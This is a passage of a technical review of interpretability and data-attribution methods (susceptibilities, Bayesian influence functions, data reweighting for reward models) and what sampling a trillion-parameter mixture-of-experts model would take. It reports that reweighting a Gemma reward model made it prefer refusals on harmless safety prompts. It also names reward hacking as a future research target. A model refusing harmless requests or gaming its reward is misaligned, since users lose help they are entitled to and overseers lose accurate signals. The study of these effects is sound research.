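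The paper explains the clusters through modes, which are patterns in the data that link contexts to continuations. Suppose that one context is always followed by a capital letter, another always by a new line, and a third by either one equally often. A singular value decomposition of these probabilities gives two modes. One treats the two continuations alike and the other contrasts them, and the ambiguous context plays no part in the contrast. For a token $y$ in context $x$, the list of susceptibilities is

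$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{a,b} s_{ab}(xy)\,\chi_{ab} - \bar\chi.$$

Here $s_{ab}(xy)$ measures how much context pattern $a$ and continuation pattern $b$ account for $y$ following $x$, $\chi_{ab}$ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. Because $s_{ab}$ depends only on the data, tokens that cluster together in one model should also do so in another model that has learned the same patterns.

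The team tested this in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They recomputed the susceptibilities of the same 780,000 tokens in each model and rebuilt the links, but kept the clusters from Pythia-14M. In every model, the clusters' conductance stayed well below 1, compared with about 1 for random groups.

Random groups are an easy baseline to beat because many clusters consist of occurrences of a single token, such as an opening bracket, and any measurement that depends on the token's identity would group those occurrences together. A harder test would compare multiplication asterisks with a random mixture of asterisks. If the multiplication asterisks had the lower conductance in Pythia-1.4B, that model would also be distinguishing multiplication from other uses of the asterisk.

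When the team searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found fewer, between 241 and 358, with 249 in Pythia-1.4B. Most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A model a hundred times larger has presumably learned more patterns, so the method probably recovers a smaller share of them. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models, that distances become noisier when each token has 410 susceptibilities instead of 32, and that responses to many more patterns may blur the clusters. They also used $n\beta = 3$ for models up to 160 million parameters and 10 for the two largest, so the change in settings could explain part of the drop.

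To compare the clusters with another method, the team used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. None were available for Pythia-14M, so the team used features from three layers of Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match, and nearly all of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. This rules out features that respond to everything, but a feature that responds to every opening bracket could still match a cluster for one particular use of brackets.

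Gordon and colleagues' run without the loss is the better evidence that the sampler contributes something. They set $n\beta$ to zero in Pythia-14M, so the draws were only random noise around the trained weights. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and their average size fell from 976 tokens to 567. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The loss clearly made a difference in this model. Ji and colleagues' test of the bracket feature lacked this noise-only comparison, and there is none for the larger models, where it is harder to sample well.

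### Influence functions in Pythia-2.8B

A classical influence function predicts how upweighting training example $i$ would change a quantity $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi) = -g_\phi^\top H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $g_\phi$ and $g_i$ are gradients with respect to the weights and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. For a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable by ignoring interactions between layers and building each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, which for this layer have about 34 million entries in total. The errors from this simplification remain however much data one uses. The BIF avoids the simplification, but its accuracy depends on the sampler.

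Pythia-2.8B is the largest model for which Kreer and colleagues show individual influences. They correlated the losses on single tokens across the sampled weights. The strongest correlations linked words with related meanings, such as "She" with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals". These examples show that the sampled weights contain information about meaning, but not that upweighting one word in training would improve the prediction of the other. Comparing the model's internal activations for the two words might find many of the same pairs without sampling.

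The best accuracy tests are the retraining experiments on ResNet-9, a much smaller image classifier. Kreer and colleagues repeated these experiments with five random seeds and predicted the loss after each retraining by adding up the influences of the images it used. The BIF did slightly worse than EK-FAC on larger sets of images, though within the margin of error, and slightly better on smaller ones. Both beat two simpler gradient-based methods, TRAK and GradSim.

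The BIF did much worse on language, scoring only half as high as EK-FAC on the fine-tuned Pythia-14M. Its hundredfold speed advantage applies to larger Pythia models, but nobody has measured its accuracy on those.

### Reweighting the data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model

Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to change a model, an approach called patterning. Their reward model started from Gemma 2 9B Instruct and learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which one answer was marked as better. If the model gives the chosen answer a reward $r^+$ and the rejected answer $r^-$, its loss on the pair is

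$$\ell = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}.$$

Reward models trained this way often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by presenting each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. The original model was right in 87.6% of Easy comparisons and 42.4% of Hard ones, the latter being worse than guessing.

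The team sampled this model with RMSprop-SGLD at $n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$. At each of the 400 draws, they evaluated the loss on all the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. The covariances form a matrix $\hat\chi$ with three rows and 74,508 columns, where each column estimates how upweighting one training pair would change the three RM-Bench losses.

Patterning reads this matrix backwards. The researcher chooses a target $d\mu$, a list of desired changes in the three losses, and computes a weight for each training pair $j$:

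$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\hat\chi_j^\top(\hat\chi\hat\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu,$$

where $\hat\chi_j$ is the pair's column and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For example, suppose there are only Easy and Hard losses and three training pairs. Upweighting pair A raises the Easy loss by 1 and lowers the Hard loss by 1, pair B does the opposite, and pair C raises both by 1. For the target $(1, -1)$, the weights at $\alpha = 1$ are 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C.

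At $\alpha = 3$, B's weight would be $-0.5$. The team handled negative weights by swapping the chosen and rejected answers and using the weight's absolute value. They call this a heuristic because the resulting gradient differs in size from the one a true negative weight would give.

The inversion can also amplify noise. If two losses respond almost identically to every training pair, a target that moves them apart depends on small, poorly measured differences. Wang and colleagues note that a good estimate of the matrix doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its inverse. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\hat\chi\hat\chi^\top$ before inverting would help, but they didn't test this.

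For the main result, they chose the target $(2, -1, -2)$ for Easy, Normal and Hard, with $\alpha = 250$, and trained new reward models on the reweighted data. They also tried a target with 15 losses, one for each part of the benchmark in each of five subject areas. The table gives accuracies in percent and changes in percentage points, averaged over five seeds, with standard errors.

| Test | Original data | Three-loss target | Change | Change with 15-loss target |
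|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | −14.0 ± 1.4 | −5.6 ± 0.9 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | −1.5 ± 0.4 | +0.6 ± 0.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | +10.2 ± 1.2 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | +1.7 ± 0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | −1.4 ± 0.4 | −4.3 ± 0.5 |

With the three-loss target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard comparisons shrank from 45.2 points to 17.0, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers. The gap disappeared on chat questions, but on code, accuracy for Hard comparisons rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

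The team chose the target and its strength using results on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. The 14.2-point gain on Hard is similar to SteerRM's best reported gain of 13.2 points, which was on a different reward model. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside the model and needs no retraining.

### Could something simpler have produced the weights?

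Length is the obvious candidate. The weights tend to be lower for pairs whose chosen answer is longer, but the correlation is only $-0.23$. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone. In a single run, these raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. They did not tune the strength of this baseline, so a milder version might have done as well as patterning.

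Comparing gradients is another candidate. With the Gemma settings, the cutoff $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is about 167. If the curvature is below that in nearly all directions, the leading term of each covariance is the dot product of two gradients divided by $\gamma$. Computing that term takes one gradient per training pair instead of 400 loss evaluations, which is less than 1% of the compute.

The loss can still matter when the cutoff is high. For example, the cutoff in Pythia-14M was 100, and removing the loss changed the clusters substantially. Higher-order terms may matter, and small effects can add up over many directions. Retraining on weights computed from gradients and comparing the results would settle the question for Gemma.

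### The side effect on safety prompts

Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the correct answer helps the user and the wrong one refuses. With the three-loss target, accuracy on the Easy version of these comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to guessing.

Wang and colleagues suspected that length was responsible, because a helpful answer is usually longer than a refusal. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, so retraining on those pairs pushed the model toward the refusal.

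Resetting these 2,112 weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the downweighted pairs caused most of the fall. The researchers could use the weights to test the refusal explanation, but they had to think of it themselves.

The 15-loss target largely avoided the problem, and scores on these comparisons fell by only 1.7 points. It did so because it included harmless safety prompts as a separate concern, which requires the researcher to anticipate what might go wrong. It also lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy about three times as much as the simpler target did, so protecting the listed categories did not prevent losses elsewhere.

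### Using the weights in other models

The team then used the Gemma 2 9B weights to train reward models based on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed no susceptibilities for these models and did not sample the 27-billion-parameter one, so the largest model sampled still has 9 billion parameters. The table gives the changes for the three-loss target, in percentage points.

| Model trained on the reweighted data | Sampled? | Easy | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
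|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No | −17.7 ± 2.3 | +16.0 ± 1.0 | −1.0 ± 0.5 | −3.2 ± 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | −14.0 ± 1.4 | +14.2 ± 1.2 | −0.4 ± 0.4 | −1.4 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | −16.0 ± 1.2 | +13.6 ± 0.8 | −1.2 ± 0.3 | −2.2 ± 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −2.1 ± 1.1 | +2.8 ± 1.6 | +0.1 ± 0.3 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |

Within the Gemma family, the data weights worked about as well in the other models as in the one that produced them. A team could therefore save a lot of compute by sampling a small model and using the resulting weights to train a larger one. The experiment shows that data weights can be useful at 27 billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether SGLD would work in a model of that size or what the model's susceptibilities would be.

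The weak result for Llama is harder to explain. Its original reward model had a similar bias, scoring 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard, so there was plenty to correct. If the weights described only the training data, they should have helped Llama too. Either they also reflect something specific to Gemma models, or differences in training weakened their effect. Llama's learning rate, for example, was five times Gemma 2 9B's. Computing susceptibilities for Llama would help distinguish these explanations.

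To study model size, Gordon and colleagues took new measurements in each larger model and checked whether groups found in a small one still held together. Wang and colleagues instead measured only one model, then tested whether the resulting change to the data also worked in others.

### Does the posterior response predict training?

A susceptibility describes how the posterior distribution around a fixed checkpoint would change if the data changed and the distribution had time to settle. The path that training takes also depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps, so a susceptibility may not show what would happen if training continued.

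A model with two weights shows how the shifts in the posterior and in training can disagree. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 along $x$ and 0.01 along $y$, and a small change in the data pushes both weights upwards equally. The quantity of interest is $\phi = y - 3x$. The table gives the shifts per unit of push. The posterior shifts use the Gemma values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the training shifts use gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001.

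| | Shift in $x$ | Shift in $y$ | Change in $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.0038 | 0.0060 | −0.005 |
| After 10 training steps | 0.0065 | 0.0100 | −0.010 |
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.0100 | 0.9950 | +0.965 |

At first, training moves $\phi$ in the direction that the posterior predicts. From step 29 on, the change has the opposite sign, because $y$ keeps moving long after $x$ has settled, while the pull in the posterior stops $y$ from moving that far. A weaker pull would give the right sign, but then the draws might leave the region where the model behaves like the checkpoint.

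The reward-model experiment answers part of this objection. Wang and colleagues trained new reward models on the reweighted data, starting from Gemma 2 9B Instruct rather than the sampled checkpoint. Measurements at the end of one run therefore helped to choose data for a new run, and the benefit appeared across five seeds. This result would be very hard to explain if posterior responses were unrelated to training.

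But choosing a useful direction is much easier than predicting what training will do. At the strength the team used, the linear formula predicts that the Easy loss will rise by about 2, the Normal loss will fall by 1 and the Hard loss by 2. A loss can't be negative, so the Normal loss would have to start above 1, but a model that gives every answer the same reward has a loss of 0.69. Wang and colleagues accept that they were far outside the range where the linear approximation should hold, and describe the direction's usefulness as an empirical finding. Normal accuracy also fell slightly, although the target included a lower Normal loss.

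The existing measurements would allow a stricter test without any new sampling or training. The matrix for the 15 losses can be used to predict how the three-loss weights should change each loss, including the loss on harmless safety prompts. Comparing these predictions with the losses of the five retrained models would show whether the collapse on harmless safety prompts could have been predicted from the susceptibilities.

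To test the objection itself, a researcher could save the reward model with its optimizer state and continue training two copies on the same batches in the same order, giving one group of examples slightly more weight in one copy. The difference between the copies' losses after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would show how long, if at all, the posterior response predicts the effect of training. Repeating the test at earlier checkpoints would matter most for developmental interpretability, because all three studies sampled only finished models.

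## What a frontier model adds to the problem

Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish a parameter count, so an open model is the easiest way to see what sampling a larger system would require. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. That is about 117 times as many as the largest model sampled so far. Mistral Large 4 ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general intelligence index, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, so it is not the most capable model available.

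Pythia and Gemma 2 are dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it has 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses four of them at each step, plus a shared one that always runs. In such models, the experts usually replace a layer's MLP block, and a small network called the router scores them for each token and picks those with the highest scores. The released version uses about 52 billion weights per token, though ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gave 49 billion for the earlier preview.

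### Memory grows faster than compute

The table assumes a sampler that keeps four 32-bit numbers per weight and uses the same 65.5 million tokens as the budget for Pythia-6.9B.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral Large 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9 billion | 1.05 trillion | 117 |
| Weights active per token | 9 billion | 52 billion | 5.8 |
| Memory for the sampler | 144 GB | 16.8 TB | 117 |
| GPUs with 80 GB needed to hold it | 2 | 210 | 105 |
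| GPU-hours per checkpoint | 4.9 | 28 | 5.8 |

Memory depends on all the weights, because the sampler changes the weights of every expert, but compute depends mainly on the active weights. By the same ratio, a study like Wang and colleagues' Gemma study, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours, would take about 11,600.

These figures assume that the larger model needs no more sampling steps, which may be wrong. If its LLC estimate is 100 times higher, $n\beta$ has to rise by a factor of 100 to keep the draws' average excess loss the same, and $\gamma$ has to rise by the same factor to keep the cutoff unchanged. The relative minibatch noise grows with $\eta(n\beta)^2$, so the step size $\eta$ has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to keep the noise constant. A flat direction takes about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to relax, so it would need 100 times as many steps. One checkpoint would then take about 2,800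 GPU-hours, and 154 checkpoints about 440,000.

Checkpoints from the model's training are harder to obtain than the hardware. According to news.at, the weights have been publicly downloadable from Hugging Face since 29 October, but press coverage describes only the finished model and compressed versions of it, not a base model or intermediate checkpoints. A set of 154 checkpoints in 16-bit precision would fill 323 TB.

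### When a token changes experts

A small change to the weights also changes the router's scores. If a token's fourth- and fifth-ranked experts had almost equal scores, the router may send the token to a different expert, and the model's output jumps. The theory behind the LLC assumes a loss without such jumps. Measurements on dense models can't show how much the jumps matter, but a calculation with one weight shows what could go wrong.

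Suppose moving a router weight by $u$ in either direction sends a fraction $r|u|$ of the tokens to a worse expert, which raises the loss on each by $J$. The average loss then rises by $rJ|u|$, and the settings with excess loss below $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\epsilon/(rJ)$, so the exponent is 1. For a smooth loss, one weight can contribute at most $1/2$. An estimate above half the number of weights would therefore no longer prove that a chain had diverged.

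SGLD would also sample the wrong distribution. As long as a token stays with its expert, its loss in this example does not depend on $u$, so the computed gradient is zero even though the average loss slopes upwards. Only the pull then limits how far the chain spreads along $u$. With $rJ = 0.1$ and $n\beta = \gamma = 10{,}000$, a correct sampler would give an estimate of 0.98, while SGLD would give 7.98. Raising $n\beta$ to 100,000 would bring the correct estimate very close to 1 and the SGLD estimate to 79.8.

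The problem may be milder in a real model. Router scores usually also weight the chosen experts' outputs, which gives the router some gradient, and training may leave nearly tied experts about equally good for a token. Researchers could test this by counting the routing choices that differ between the checkpoint and a draw, and measuring how the loss changes on the affected tokens. The gradient-free sampler that Ji and colleagues used on Pythia-1B would handle the jumps correctly because it accepts or rejects each proposal by its actual loss.

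Another remedy is to record which experts each token uses at the checkpoint and make every draw use the same ones. For a million tokens and 60 layers, the record would take up only 240 MB. But the estimate would then leave out whatever the model has learned about choosing experts.

### Experts that rarely run

An average expert in Mistral Large 4 processes one token in 32. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, the curvature along that expert's weights is about $1/32$ of what it would be if every token used it. Suppose a direction has curvature 32 times the cutoff $\gamma/(n\beta)$ in an expert that processes every token. It would contribute 0.485 to the LLC estimate there, but the same direction would contribute 0.25 in an average expert and 0.005 in one that runs a hundredth as often as average. Its contribution to the true LLC is $1/2$ in all three cases.

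A low estimate may therefore mean only that the expert processes few tokens in the sampling text. Averaging the loss over only the tokens that each expert processes would make comparisons between experts fairer, but it would change the loss function being studied.

An expert that receives no tokens has no loss gradient, so noise moves its weights until the pull stops them. Preconditioning can make this worse. If the running average of squared gradients keeps 99% of its value at each step, the average falls to 1% of its starting value after about 460 steps without a token, and the step size grows up to tenfold unless the constant $a$ limits it. By the time the router next sends a token there, noise has scrambled the expert's weights.

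### Perturbations smaller than the number format

Mistral's previous large model, with 675 billion parameters, came in an 8-bit format called FP8, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. The usual FP8 format for weights keeps four significant binary digits, so neighbouring values differ by roughly 6 to 12%. In Pythia-1B, displacing a single component by 5% of the typical weight size was nearly always safe. Many safe displacements would therefore round back to the original value in FP8.

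A researcher can copy FP8 weights exactly into 32-bit precision and sample at that precision, using 16-bit multiplications. But if the developer kept more precise weights during training, the released weights already differ from those by a rounding error of about 2.4%. Errors of that size did almost no harm to single components of Pythia-1B, but in the released model they affect every weight at once.

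The developer has a different problem if training kept precise weights but rounded them to 8 bits for each multiplication. Suppose a sampler adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 to precise weights near 0.02. After rounding, most weights are unchanged and a few move by a full step of 0.002, so the standard deviation of the noise becomes 0.00056, nearly three times what the sampler added. Switching to more precise multiplications avoids this, but the loss then differs slightly from the one that training reduced.

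### Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset

ITPro reports that Mistral released the preview on 6 October while its reinforcement learning run was still in progress. Lautier writes that the run continued for three weeks and that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, rose from 28% to 41%. Researchers doing a developmental study would want checkpoints from such a period.

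In pretraining, the text stays the same while the weights change, so the loss $L_n(w)$ has a clear meaning for every $w$. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers or actions and receives rewards for them, so the data depends on the weights.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the model's own. Suppose that the model has recorded $n$ episodes, each under the weights it had at the time. Let $g_i$ be how far the reward in episode $i$ fell short of the best expected reward from the same starting point. Let $k_i(w)$ be the probability of that episode under some other setting $w$, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The estimated regret at $w$ is

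$$\hat G(w) = \frac{k_1(w)\,g_1 + \dots + k_n(w)\,g_n}{n}.$$

An episode that the new weights would make twice as likely counts twice. The posterior is then proportional to $\exp(-n\beta\,\hat G(w))$ times a prior. The team proves that the LLC of the regret governs where this posterior concentrates, as the LLC of the loss does in ordinary learning.

The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds if actions have predictable results and the model can represent an optimal policy. It could hold for a model that answers a prompt and receives a fixed score, but an agent that searches the web can exceed the best expected reward by chance. The probability ratio also becomes unreliable for long answers. If the log-probability of each token shifts randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer typically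 changes by a factor of about 24.

The experiments are tiny compared with Mistral Large 4. A simulated mouse looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid with 14,520 possible states, and judging by the layer sizes, the network has about 200,000 parameters. In the main setting, the cheese appears in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The table shows the average LLC estimates from 25 training runs, with standard deviations.

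| Stage | What the mouse does | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 ± 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 ± 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 ± 85 |

Regret dropped at each transition. The team could calculate regret exactly and identified the stages from the mouse's behaviour, so the stages do not depend on the LLC estimates. The estimates themselves are less reliable. At the team's $n\beta$ of 1,000, an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies earn on average 0.33 less reward than the checkpoint, out of a maximum of 1. The team warns that regret, unlike an ordinary language-model loss, has an upper limit, so badly damaged policies provide little information.

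Such measurements could matter for safety because a mouse whose training stopped at the second stage would seek the corner instead of the cheese. In the Bayesian version of the theory, if the second stage's regret were 0.1 higher than the third's, the gap of about 200 between their estimates would delay the switch to the third stage until about 20,000 episodes. Nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary reinforcement learning follows this rule.

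Repeating the measurement on a language model would take far more compute. Each estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 starting positions per step, or 144 million episodes if each position needs one. At 1,000 tokens per answer, generating the text and computing gradients in Mistral Large 4 would take about 83,000 GPU-hours per checkpoint. A language model might need fewer episodes, but the team leaves language models to future work. The names of recent uploads on Timaeus's Hugging Face page suggest reinforcement learning on Pythia-1B and on models with 410 million parameters. Models of about this size would be a sensible next test.

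### Who could make the measurement

The developer is in the best position to apply these methods. It has the training data, the reward system and any checkpoints it kept. It also has the computing power, since the 3,800 Nvidia chips that Lautier says Mistral used to train Large 4 are far more than the sampler needs. An outside team with enough GPUs could sample the released model, but not earlier stages of its development. Without the training data, the team could still use the KL divergence from the model's own predictions on other text.

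Outsiders cannot sample a closed model's weights, because an ordinary interface returns answers but doesn't let them change the weights or compute gradients. A developer could run an outside team's sampling code and return only the losses, so the weights would never leave its servers. The losses for a million probe tokens and 400 draws would take up about 1.6 GB.

The Pythia and Gemma measurements come mainly from Timaeus, the UK AI Security Institute, the University of California, Los Angeles, and the research group Resolution, none of which is a frontier developer. A frontier developer could have made similar measurements without publishing them. For 2025, Timaeus aimed to reach models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions, but acknowledged that it had not yet established whether the methods would work on frontier models. Published measurements have not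 yet reached that size.

### Measuring something smaller

Smaller models from the same family are the most practical substitute. Data weights transferred from Gemma 2 9B to the 27-billion-parameter version, which suggests that some findings carry over. Mistral has promised a family of smaller models, according to Lautier. But researchers can't use a small model to study how an ability develops if only the large one acquires it, and they can't use a dense model to study routing. A small mixture-of-experts model with public checkpoints would be better for the first test of the sampler.

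Sampling only some of Mistral Large 4's weights would avoid most of the memory problem. If the 998 billion inactive weights belong to the 124 experts that a token skips, each expert has about 8 billion weights across all layers, and the parts that always run have about 20 billion. Sampling only those 20 billion would take about 320 GB, plus 610 GB for a 4-bit copy of the whole model. About 12 GPUs with 80 GB each could hold this, not counting activations. The result would describe attention and the other shared parts but leave out nearly all the experts. It would also apply to a model slightly changed by compression.

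Outsiders can record development themselves by fine-tuning a model. The licence for Mistral Large 4 allows further training, so a team could start from the released weights, train on data it knows, and save as many checkpoints as it wants. Training and sampling only a small set of added weights would keep memory use manageable. Wang and colleagues suggest extending measurements from reward models to the language models trained against them, to study reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways). Such a study could show how a behaviour changes during fine-tuning, but if the behaviour depends on something the model learned in pretraining, only the developer has the checkpoints that would show how that formed.
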